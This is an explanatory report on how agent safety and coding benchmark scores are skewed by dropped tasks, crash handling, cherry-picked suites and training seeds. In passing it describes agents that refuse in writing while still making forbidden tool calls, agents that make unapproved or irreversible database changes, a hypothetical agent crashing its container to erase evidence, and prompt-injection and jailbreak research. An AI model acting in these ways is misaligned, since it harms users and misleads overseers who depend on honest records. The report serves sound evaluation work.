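Developers routinely left out tasks when they reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the research group's own tests, states that OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489. Epoch AI itself uses 484. A common reason is infrastructure problems, such as tests that need network access or projects that are incompatible with the software versions specified for them.

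OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent on 477 of 500 tasks. It names the 23 omitted tasks, whose solutions did not reliably pass on the company's infrastructure. The score is probably an average over several runs, since 74.9 percent of 477 is 357.3 tasks. On all 500 tasks, GPT-5 would have scored 71.5 percent if it had failed every omitted task and 76.1 percent if it had solved them all.

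Epoch AI calculates that its exclusion of 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points. The true effect was probably much smaller, because it also calculates that leaving out those tasks would lower GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9 to 59.8 percent. Models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once on that leaderboard, so not all of the excluded tasks were impossible.

Even a small effect from omitted tasks can decide a close comparison. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1*, published the same week as OpenAI's announcement, reports 74.5 percent on all 500 tasks and notes that OpenAI's scores cover only 477. GPT-5 appeared to lead Opus 4.1 by 0.4 points, but it would have had to solve about 15 of the 23 omitted tasks to match Opus 4.1 on the full set. GPT-5's lead over OpenAI's earlier model o3 is more reliable, because OpenAI omitted the same tasks for both. That lead was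 5.8 points on the 477 tasks and would still have been 0.9 points on all 500 if o3 had solved every omitted task and GPT-5 none.

OpenAI has since stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Most of the flawed tasks had tests that accepted only one particular implementation or checked for features not mentioned in the task description. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions during training.

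The audit supports excluding broken tasks, but it also shows how a search for them can become one-sided. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model often failed them. If a model solved 375 of the 500 tasks but none of the 82 flawed ones, dropping those 82 would raise its score from 75 to 90 percent. OpenAI did not recalculate its scores this way. An audit of the tasks that models usually solve might have found the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong answers, and dropping those tasks would lower the score.

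### Reporting one suite or one benchmark

Safety benchmarks often group their tasks into suites, such as banking, travel and email. Suppose a developer tests an old and a new model on four suites of 50 episodes, and both models have a 10 percent chance of misbehaving in each episode. The difference between their unsafe rates on one suite has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or 6 percentage points. If the developer reports only the suite with the largest gain, the expected gain is 1.03 standard deviations, as for the best of four runs, or about 6 points. On average, the published unsafe rate falls from 13.1 percent for the old model to 6.9 percent for the new one, so the new model seems almost twice as safe.

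Dividing the episodes into more, smaller suites increases the expected false gain, because the developer has more suites to choose from and the result on each is noisier. With eight suites of 25 episodes, the expected false gain is about 12 points. As with choosing among runs, the gain is smaller if most tasks turn out the same way every time.

Developers can also choose among benchmarks, which may disagree for reasons other than chance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how often an agent carries out a user's harmful request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. The table shows results for five of the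 models, with one attempt per case. Higher rates are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate of all twelve models on AgentDojo and the highest on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. By choosing which benchmark to quote, its developer could truthfully call it the safest of the group and a competitor could call it the least safe. Li and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every benchmark ranks the models in the same order and averages 0.25 for four random orders. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10.

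Some of this disagreement comes from measurement problems. Ten of the twelve models scored exactly 0 on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them. Ten of the eleven models that completed AgentHarm scored between 4 and 20 percent on only 50 cases, so many of the differences between them could be noise. The benchmarks also test different kinds of misbehaviour, and a model can resist one kind well but not another.

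That explanation does not cover the two prompt-injection benchmarks, where the same models scored 100 percent on one and 0 percent on the other. Li and colleagues interpret the 100 percent scores as real vulnerability, partly because most of AgentDojo's suites ranked the models similarly. However, a scoring fault common to all the suites would also produce similar rankings, so this contradiction needs checking before anyone relies on it.

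### Episodes without a clear verdict

Some episodes end without a clear answer to whether the agent behaved safely. The container may crash, time may run out, the agent may refuse the task, or a judge model may give a reply that the scoring program cannot parse. The evaluator then has to drop the episode, retry it or assign it a result.

Suppose 160 of 200 episodes finish, 16 of them unsafely, and the other 40 crash and leave no usable record. The unsafe rate then depends heavily on how the evaluator treats the 40 crashed episodes.

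| Treatment of the 40 crashed episodes | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 16/200 | 8% |
| Drop them | 16/160 | 10% |
| Count them as unsafe | 56/200 | 28% |

Retrying the 40 until they finish also gives about 10 percent if the retried episodes go the same way as the first 160.

Benchmarks that measure success often count a crash as a failure. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data analysis, does this and calls the choice conservative because it penalizes models that crash. In a safety test, the same convention can make an agent look safer than it is, because an agent that accomplished nothing also did no recorded harm. Similarly, an evaluator who records every crashed episode as a failed attack can understate the attack success rate. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, avoids this problem by not treating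 unscored episodes as refusals or as successful decisions not to act.

Timeouts need a different treatment, because the agent may have done the harm before time ran out. The refund agent could issue an improper credit in its third step and then take unproductive steps until it times out. Evaluators can grade whatever state the agent left behind. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench results, grades task success this way and finds that 11.8 percent of the timed-out episodes it graded had passed. It filtered out other infrastructure failures, which made up roughly 27 percent of the original episodes. The weakest agents timed out more often than they finished with a wrong answer, so dropping timeouts would have helped them most.

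A refusal is usually a safe outcome, so excluding refusals raises the reported unsafe rate. If an agent refuses 60 of 200 requests and acts unsafely on 14 others, its unsafe rate is 7 percent of all episodes but 10 percent of the 140 it attempted. Either figure can be useful. But if a developer quotes the 10 percent for an old model and the 7 percent for a new one, the 3-point improvement comes only from switching denominators.

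Evaluators also have to check an agent's tool calls before counting a refusal as safe, because an agent can refuse in writing and still make a forbidden call. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reanalysed published data from GAP, a benchmark for agents with tools. Of 4,855 responses whose text GAP had labelled safe, 1,002 included a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those the agent had refused the request in writing.

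Unparseable output can come from the agent or from the model judging it. *From Evidence to Action* counts invalid tool calls as failures by the agent, which makes sense because users would run into them too. An unreadable reply from the judge is not evidence about the agent, and evaluation programs handle it differently. Masters and colleagues found that VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, drops the whole task, while the testing tool promptfoo gives a score of zero.

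Published studies follow no single convention. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes infrastructure failures and counts timeouts as failed tasks. *SkillsBench* (2026) gives zero to every episode that ended in a runtime error and lists the errors by type. Only 78 of its 9,396 episodes ended this way, mostly because commands ran past their time limit, so the choice could hardly have affected its overall results.

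### When crashes depend on the agent

Dropping crashed episodes can bias a score when crashes are not random. In Anthropic's experiment with computing resources, which moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points, crashes depended partly on the approach the agent chose. The strictest setting killed any container that exceeded the recommended memory, even for a moment. On one statistical task, some models began by installing a large collection of data-science libraries and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the necessary mathematics from scratch, which needed far less memory.

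When Anthropic tripled the limits, most of the crashes were prevented but the success rate did not clearly change, so most of the crashed episodes would have failed anyway. Dropping them would therefore have inflated the score. At the strictest setting, 5.8 percent of episodes crashed. If an agent solves 60 percent of all its episodes and would have failed every one that crashed, dropping the crashed episodes raises its score to about 64 percent.

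The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 tasks with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators document and match their set-ups.

In a safety test, a crash can also destroy evidence. Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 20 of 200 episodes, and in 10 of those it runs a command that crashes the container and erases the record of what happened. An evaluator who drops the crashed episodes finds 10 unsafe episodes in 190, or 5.3 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. Retrying the crashed episodes until they finish would not fix this, because it gives the agent another chance after each destructive command.

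*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks and servers, reruns attempts that fail before the agent starts work and scores all others. If the agent disables a network connection, the attempt fails the relevant checks, and if the damage prevents the checks from running, the attempt scores zero. An agent therefore cannot get a retry by breaking its own environment. An equivalent rule in a safety benchmark would count such an episode as unsafe.

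### What evaluation software reports

Readers could allow for exclusions if they knew how many there were. In April 2026, Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 public repositories that calculate benchmark scores, training metrics or leaderboard rankings. None showed the number of failed, errored or skipped episodes beside the headline score.

The repositories make up 51 entries, because one of them has two scoring methods that treat failures differently. Eleven entries count serious failures in the score without flagging them. Another 31 drop failures without showing how many, and the other 9 log failures somewhere, but not beside the score. These groups are approximate, since VisualWebArena is among the 11 even though it drops tasks, and promptfoo is among the 31 even though it scores unreadable judgments as zero.

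The audit also traced how different programs would handle a container timing out while it tests an agent's solution to a SWE-bench task. The official software counts the task as a failure. Two popular scaffolds, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent, leave it out of the submitted results, which shrinks the denominator. Another program, verifiers, may retry and record a success. None of these programs reports how it handled the timeout.

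Masters and colleagues selected the repositories to cover different kinds of software, so their results do not estimate how common the problem is in general. They also examined code rather than papers, and a research team can count its failures even if its software does not display them, as the *SkillsBench* team did. They found that researchers using the usual tools have to count failures themselves.

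Masters and colleagues rescored archived results under different reporting rules to measure how much the rules matter. They did not rerun the agents, so the rules alone caused every difference in the table.

| Benchmark | Rules compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Different grading software | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Different ways of extracting the answer | 1.0 point |
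| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed matching rules or a judge model | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Missing solutions counted as failures or dropped | Gap between two agents falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Final state of the database or sequence of tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | Better than the median entry or good enough for a gold medal | 20.9 points |

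Changing the rule on τ-bench also reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest effect, 20.9 points, came from using two definitions of success on MLE-Bench, not from excluding episodes. The pass rates under the two definitions were 34.2 and 13.3 percent.

The only clear test of how the denominator affects scores compares two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, on SWE-bench Verified, both using GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Leaving each scaffold's unsubmitted tasks out of its denominator therefore raised SWE-agent's score more and reduced Agentless's lead by 2.3 points. The effect is modest, but many claimed improvements are no larger.

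Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a *rollout card* with their scores ("rollout" is their word for an episode). The card contains a record of each episode: the task, the environment, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results of those calls, the files it produced, the timing and how the episode ended. The record shows a crash as a change of status, so the crash isn't lost even if it interrupts the logging. The card also lists every rule used to turn the records into a score, with the version of the code where available.

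Each rule comes with what the proposal calls a *drops manifest*, which lists the records and fields the score used, the episodes it filtered out and the details it merged or ignored. If privacy or licensing prevents publication of part of a record, the card has to list what is missing and give the reason. A reader who disagrees with the treatment of timeouts could then recalculate the score under another rule without paying to run the agent again. Masters and colleagues built the format into ERGON, their open-source training software, and released 21 examples, though other software can produce the same files.

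They acknowledge that a rollout card does not prevent selective reporting. A developer could make five runs and publish a complete and accurate card for the best one. The card would include every episode in that run but no information about the other four.

### When an exclusion is fair

The main argument for exclusions is that a broken task measures nothing. If the reference solution fails the tests on an evaluator's machines, no agent can pass, and keeping the task narrows the differences between agents' scores. For example, GPT-5's 5.8-point lead over o3 would have shrunk to 5.5 points if OpenAI had kept the 23 tasks it omitted and both models had failed them all. Similarly, if failures caused by an overloaded server counted against an agent, its score would partly depend on the reliability of the laboratory's equipment.

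For an exclusion rule to be fair, the evaluator must set it without seeing how the excluded tasks or episodes turned out, and must apply it to both sides of the comparison, such as the model before and after safety training. Writing the rule down before collecting data, as in preregistration, makes the first condition easier to check. OpenAI excluded the same 23 tasks for both GPT-5 and o3, but a comparison between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 fails the second condition because only Opus 4.1 had to attempt those tasks.

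*Accelerate Bench* used a fair rule to choose which episodes to count, based on when an episode finished and whether it was valid, not on its score. It needed three scored episodes from each of eight agents on each of 32 tasks, or 768 in total. Another 414 episodes went unscored, mainly because connections to the models failed or the infrastructure cancelled them. For 49 combinations of agent and task, the researchers had more than three valid episodes, so they kept the three most recent and left out the other 65.

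*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) excludes episodes by a rule that depends on the outcome. Its agents deal with a simulated user, and an audit of all 1,910 exchanges found that 11 percent of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. The researchers excluded an affected episode only if the mistake could have changed a criterion that the agent failed. They kept episodes in which a mistake might have helped the agent pass, so the exclusions could only raise the scores. They also calculated the results without these exclusions, and no agent's completion or trust rate changed by more than 0.8 points.

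Benchmark maintainers sometimes have good reason to remove tasks because of how agents did on them. Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks for version 4.0, including two that every model in the latest generation solved in all five attempts and two that triggered refusals. Its maintainers require fresh runs when the set of tasks or the agent's environment changes, but only regrading when the scoring changes. This keeps comparisons within a version fair. If a safety benchmark removed the tasks on which every agent behaved well, its unsafe rates would rise even though no agent had changed, so scores from before and after the removal would not be comparable.

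A rule can meet both conditions and still mislead if one agent crashes more often because of its own behaviour. Evaluators can show how much this could matter by calculating the unsafe rate twice, first counting every missing episode as safe and then as unsafe. The difference between the two rates equals the share of episodes missing. In one set of experiments, *From Evidence to Action* scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned episodes, so missing data could change an overall rate by only about half a percentage point.

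When an evaluator compares two agents, the uncertainties from their missing episodes add. Suppose the unsafe rate among scored episodes falls from 10 to 7 percent, and each agent is missing 5 percent of its planned episodes. Depending on what happened in the missing episodes, the true change in this test could be anything from a 7.9-point improvement to a 2.2-point deterioration. It is probably closer to the reported 3 points than to either extreme, but readers can calculate the range only if the developer publishes the number of missing episodes for each agent.

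## Choosing among models trained with different seeds

A developer can change the score of one finished model by rerunning a benchmark or dropping episodes. A developer testing a training method can also choose which model to report, because each training run produces a different one. The training seed sets the order of the training examples, and often the starting values of newly added weights, so two models from the same recipe can have different true unsafe rates. The developer learns little about one model by repeatedly testing the other.

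Many runs of a new model can establish that it is safer than the old one, but not that the training method makes models safer, because a single trained model is only one sample of what the method produces.

### Training variance and evaluation variance

Suppose a developer trains *s* models with different seeds and runs each *m* times on the same tasks. Let σ_T be the standard deviation of the models' true unsafe rates, and σ_E the standard deviation between runs of one model. The variance of the average score is

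$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{s}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{sm}$$

All tests of a model share its deviation from the method's average, so only training more models reduces the error from training. Evaluation noise differs from run to run and averages out over all *sm* runs.

If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across training seeds and 2 points across evaluations of the same model, testing one model ten times gives a variance of 9 + 0.4, so the uncertainty about the method is 3.1 points. An error bar calculated from those ten runs would be only 0.6 points, which understates that uncertainty by a factor of nearly five. Testing five models twice each also takes ten runs, but the variance is 1.8 + 0.4 and the uncertainty falls to 1.5 points. Even unlimited testing of a single model would leave an uncertainty of 3 points.

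Training a model usually costs far more than testing it, so it can make sense to run each model several times. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per model is (σ_E/σ_T)√(*C*_T/*C*_E), where *C*_T is the cost of training a model and *C*_E is the cost of one run. If training costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number in this example is about seven.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards, encountered this problem years ago. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues called for many trials with different seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how ten runs of one algorithm, split into two groups of five, can look like runs of two different algorithms.

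### Fine-tuning the same chat model five times

Most of the safety evidence comes from chat models, which answer messages without using tools. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, meaning that they trained the finished models further. They used ordinary questions and answers, none of them about safety, from two public datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the seed, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave the saved models 440 unsafe instructions and measured harmfulness as the share that each model fulfilled.

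Harmfulness varied most with the seed in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes through Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. Training may not account for the whole gap, because Fraser and colleagues give this example while discussing tests at temperature 0.7, where random sampling adds to the variation. With 440 independent prompts, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points, so the highest and lowest of five scores would differ by at most 4.6 points on average. The observed gap is about twice that, but it is also the widest of many in the study.

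Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case, so the study's main finding held despite the variation across seeds. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with one fine-tuned model might have concluded otherwise. The study also used ordinary fine-tuning that happened to erode safety, so it doesn't show how much the results of training meant to improve safety would vary.

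### Identically trained models and jailbreaks

Fine-tuning starts from a model produced by one long pretraining run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that run matters. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it should refuse. For each of 25 selections of pretraining text, called data recipes, the researchers took three 1-billion-parameter models that another project had pretrained with different seeds. They gave each model the same safety training twice, using two further seeds, which produced 150 chat models. Each chat model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not.

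To compare two models, Chang and colleagues correlated their non-refusal rates across the prompts. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this with a method that Spearman published in 1904. They split each model's answers into odd- and even-numbered halves and correlated the rates from the two halves. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the rates from all 20 answers is ρ = 2*h*/(1 + *h*). The corrected correlation between models *a* and *b* is

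$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}}$$

For example, an observed correlation of 0.72 between two models that both have a reliability of 0.90 becomes 0.80.

| Pair of models | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different safety-training seeds | 0.984 |
| Same data recipe, different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Different data recipes | 0.779 |

Chang and colleagues found that repeating the safety training on one base model hardly changed which jailbreaks worked. Starting from another pretraining run changed which ones worked almost as much as using different data. They also pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed. Models built on separate runs of that seed correlated at only 0.844, so knowing the pretraining seed was not enough to recreate the model's weaknesses.

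Their results on how often models failed to refuse are more relevant to a reported safety gain. The data recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the safety-training seed for 19 percent. These shares are rough, with an interval of 12 to 70 percent for the data recipe. Estimates of a recipe's average from a single model had a standard error of 3.44 points. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model of each, they got a different order from the one given by the averages over all six models per recipe 23.4 percent of the time.

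With three pretraining runs and one safety-training seed per run, the standard error fell to 1.99 points. That is 3.44 divided by √3, as expected from the variance formula when evaluation noise is small.

Many research teams can afford to repeat only the safety training. If the 32 and 19 percent shares also apply to the 3.44-point error, pretraining contributes about 2.7 points and safety training about 2.1. Three safety-training seeds on one base model would reduce the error only to about 3.0 points, which is the relevant figure for a claim that a method works on models in general. For a claim about one particular base model, only the safety-training part matters, and three seeds would reduce it from 2.1 to 1.2 points.

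The most effective attack also changed from model to model. Of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67 percent of pairs with different safety-training seeds, but in only 27 percent of pairs with different pretraining runs. A developer who tests a defence only against the strongest attack on one model may therefore miss the strongest attack on another.

These were small chat models from one family. The judge missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the average non-refusal rate from 0.528 to 0.278. But judging errors probably do not explain the main result. When two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand, models that shared a pretraining run still agreed more closely than models that did not.

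### Safety gains larger than the noise

Some safety gains are much larger than the variation between seeds. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, studied six chat models. They identified components that respond to harmful requests or help produce refusals, and multiplied the weights through which those components act by fixed factors. They then tested the original and edited models on 100 attack prompts with five generation seeds. The share of safe answers rose by 19 to 64 points, depending on the model, and the standard deviation across seeds was at most 4.8 points.

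Generation seeds are evaluation seeds, not training seeds. Chu and colleagues did no training, so their method has no training seed to vary. For a method that does involve training, the same five-seed test would not measure σ_T.

A small spread across seeds does not guarantee the same gain against another attack. For a model called Guanaco, the gain was 41 points in the five-seed test but 8 points in a single run where the researchers generated new attack prompts against the edited model itself. If the standard deviations from the five-seed test apply, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so chance could plausibly explain much of the 8-point gain.

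Other studies have repeated the safety training itself, again on chat models. *SafeEvo* (2026) compared training a selected set of safety-related components with training random sets of the same size. On a Llama model, the selected components gave an attack success rate of 8.81 percent with their worst seed, while the best random set gave 11.32 percent. No choice among these models could therefore have reversed the ranking.

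*DACE* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model together, and compares this method with a rival using three seeds for each. The main safety margins were ten to a hundred times the spread between seeds, but the differences in how well the models followed instructions and complied with harmless requests were within the noise, so the experiment supports the main safety comparisons but not the other two.

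### How many models to train

Training a few extra models with different seeds can reveal a problem but not measure it precisely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The differences between these runs invalidated five conclusions that the researchers had already written down after comparing single models.

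The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, but with so few models, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The scores also don't look normally distributed. Two are nearly equal and one is far lower, so the method may usually work but occasionally fail badly. Averaging the scores hides such failures, which matter in safety training because the developer might deploy the failed model.

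Comparing two methods requires about 21σ²/*d*² trained models per method to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* at the 5 percent level, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated σ at 4.4 points and calculated that they needed about 11 models per method to detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. Both numbers exceeded their budget.

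The main objection to training with several seeds is the extra compute, and it can be reasonable to use that compute to test more models and datasets instead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested how fine-tuning can cause broad misbehaviour in 104 combinations of model and dataset, with one seed for each. It acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates leave out most of the variation between fine-tuning runs. Independent training noise tends to average out, so a pattern across all 104 combinations can still be reliable, but the result for any one combination is much less certain.

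### Evidence from tool-using agents

No study appears to have retrained a tool-using agent's own model for safety with several seeds and reported how much its unsafe rate varied. The closest evidence is in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026), which used four seeds to train a defence for an agent. The defence is a classifier that removes sentences resembling prompt injections before the agent reads them. The paper reports the mean and standard deviation across seeds on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more complex tasks.

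| Measure | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, fixed attacks | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 3.5% ± 3.1 |
| Attack success rate, attacks adapted to the defence | 8.0% ± 1.0 | 8.6% ± 1.0 |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 57.6% ± 4.8 | 36.7% ± 2.1 |

For fixed attacks on AgentDyn, the standard deviation was nearly as large as the average, so the choice of seed could greatly change the reported rate. Some of this spread may come from the agent's randomness during testing, which the figures don't separate from differences between the trained classifiers.

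The classifier still clearly helps. In another test, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, fixed attacks on AgentDyn succeeded 37.6 percent of the time without a defence and 2.2 percent with the classifier. Its rank among the best defences is uncertain, because two competitors, Progent and DRIFT, had rates of 2.2 and 2.8 percent, and differences that small could easily come from the training seed.

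Studies of agents' capabilities show that training variance depends on the method. *DAGent* (2026) trained research agents with three seeds, and the standard deviation of their scores was below 1.6 points on all three benchmarks. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) found that three models trained with its new method scored between 68.4 and 83.2 percent on ToolMind, a test of tool use. For each of two established methods, the three models' scores were within 1.6 points of each other. So a developer cannot assume that one method's training variance applies to another, even on the same benchmark.

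*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) shows that varying both training and evaluation seeds is practical for agents. It trained machine-learning research agents of two sizes with three training seeds each and tested every trained model with three evaluation seeds. Training improved the average score by 4.4 percent for the smaller model and 4.0 percent for the larger.

### Deploying the safest of five models

Suppose a developer trains five models with the same method, runs each once on a safety benchmark and deploys the one with the lowest unsafe rate. The method's average unsafe rate is 20 percent, and the standard deviations are the same as before, 3 points between models and 2 points between runs. Measured rates then have a standard deviation of √(9 + 4), or 3.6 points. If they are normally distributed, the lowest of the five is 15.8 percent on average.

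True differences between models account for 9/13 of the variance in the measured rates, so on average 9/13 of the chosen model's 4.2-point lead, or 2.9 points, is real. The other 1.3 points come from luck in testing. The chosen model's true unsafe rate therefore averages 17.1 percent.

It is sound to deploy this model. Its weights stay the same after the choice, as the chosen program did in the flight-delay experiment, so users get a model that is on average 2.9 points safer than one picked at random. But the winning score of 15.8 percent is too favourable, since a fresh run would give 17.1 percent on average. If the developer had run each model ten times before choosing, the winning score would have been too favourable by only about 0.2 points, and the chosen model's true rate would have averaged 16.6 percent.

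The retest should use new tasks, as with a choice among versions of a defence. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan trained image classifiers that differed only in their seed and split the test images into two halves. The best quarter of the classifiers on one half were only 0.02 percent better than average on the other.

Other differences between seeds carry over better from one test set to another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often it can be proved that small changes to an input will not alter a classifier's answer. The correlation between models' scores on two test sets was 0.96 in one case and 0.46 in another. Neither study tested language models, so a developer of agents would have to retest to find out how much of a chosen seed's advantage remains.

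If the developer claims only that the deployed model has a low unsafe rate, a retest on new tasks is enough. The retest does not measure the method's average rate, however. Someone who trains one model with the same method should expect a rate of 20 percent, not 17.1. Suppose an older method also averages 20 percent and the developer trains only one model with it. Even in an unbiased retest, the new method's chosen model would have an unsafe rate 2.9 points lower on average, although the methods are equally good. A fair comparison would average all the models trained with each method, or allow both methods the same number of attempts and the same selection rule.

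The developer could also define the method as training five models and keeping the safest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* allows for this by recommending averaging over seeds unless choosing a seed is explicitly part of the algorithm. One use of the method then takes all five training runs and produces only one result. To measure the method's average performance, the developer would need to train several groups of five and retest the model chosen from each.

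## What a clean run shows about an agent's safety

If an agent solves 300 of 500 ordinary tasks, one more failure lowers its score by only 0.2 percentage points. A single failure matters much more when the agent deletes records that nobody can restore, so developers want to know whether this happens at all. When such harm is rare, it may occur in one run and not in another. If a developer reports only the run without it, readers won't learn that the agent can cause it.

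Suppose an agent does irreversible harm in 1 percent of episodes. A test of 50 episodes has about a 60 percent chance of recording no such harm. If customers run 1,000 episodes a day, the agent will do irreversible harm about ten times a day.

### Damage that comes and goes

Khurdi asked whether agents that cause damage do so every time (*No Task Fails Every Time*, 2026). The study covers 2,128 episodes by nine models from six families, on 20 tasks and some variants, in simulated customer-service and IT departments. Each episode started with a fresh copy of the same database. Khurdi's software compared the database before and after the episode, and counted any change not on the task's list of permitted changes as damage. No language model judged the outcome. An agent that did the job badly but made only permitted changes failed the task without causing damage.

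The agent's tools could not undo some of the damage, such as a deleted record. In other cases, the agent acted without a required approval, which resetting the database afterwards would not supply. The scale also varied, and in one episode Mistral Small 24B reassigned 189 customer cases that it had no instruction to touch.

In the most revealing task, the agent receives instructions to reopen an incident and advance a planned change to an IT system. The change needs approval from an advisory board, and no approval is on record, so the agent should reopen the incident and stop. All nine models caused damage on this task at least once. In the longer tests, the damage rate ranged from 1 in 16 episodes for Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 12 in 16 for Llama 3.3 70B.

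Khurdi used four models to develop the benchmark and ran each one eight times on each of the 20 tasks. Thirteen model-task pairs produced damage at least once, but none did so in all eight runs. On average, 80 percent of the runs in those pairs were clean, so an evaluator who ran each pair only once would have missed the damage 80 percent of the time.

The true figure for all pairs capable of damage is probably higher, because a pair was counted only if it caused damage in at least one of eight episodes. A pair with a true damage rate of 5 percent would be counted only about a third of the time, and its observed rate would then be at least 12.5 percent.

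Eight episodes also give a poor estimate of any one pair's rate. On the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B each caused damage in 3 of their first 8 episodes. In later sets of 16 episodes, Llama caused damage in 12 and Qwen in 1. Chance could explain either change, though differences between the companies serving the models may have contributed.

### The preregistered test

Khurdi had tuned the tasks on some of the development models, so the better evidence comes from Mistral Small 24B, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2, which had never run on the benchmark. Khurdi preregistered the criteria for each claim before testing them. The table gives the main criteria.

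| Claim | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cause damage while stating that they have refused | At least one large model does this in 4 or more of 16 episodes, and it is that model's most common kind of damage | Not met |
| Damage is intermittent | At least two models have a task where the 95 percent interval for the damage rate lies between 5 and 95 percent | Met by exactly two models |
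| One clean episode usually misses the damage | Miss rate above 50 percent, across at least 8 pairs that produced damage | 57.5 percent, but only 5 pairs |
| No task causes damage every time | No such task in the new data, which must include at least 8 damaging episodes | Met, with 42 damaging episodes |

Khurdi had favoured the claim about false refusals, in which a model states a refusal but makes the forbidden change anyway. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 12 of 16 episodes. Among the new models, gpt-oss-120b did it in none of its 12 damaging episodes on the approval task, and DeepSeek V3.2 did it in 1 of 4. Following the preregistered rule, Khurdi narrowed the claim from agents in general to the Llama family.

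An evaluator who read only Llama's final messages would have recorded safe refusals, as with the responses in GAP. Similarly, the success checks in Khurdi's benchmark covered only the status of the incident and of the planned change, so they passed 18 of the new models' 20 damaging episodes on the approval task, in which the agents had altered something else.

The miss rate of 57.5 percent is weak evidence because it comes from five pairs, and Khurdi reports it as underpowered. It also depends on how the pairs are weighted. The plan specified a "pooled" rate, which could mean weighting pairs equally or by their number of damaging episodes. Weighting by episodes gives 49.4 percent, which is below the threshold. Khurdi reports both figures and did not add weaker models to reach eight pairs.

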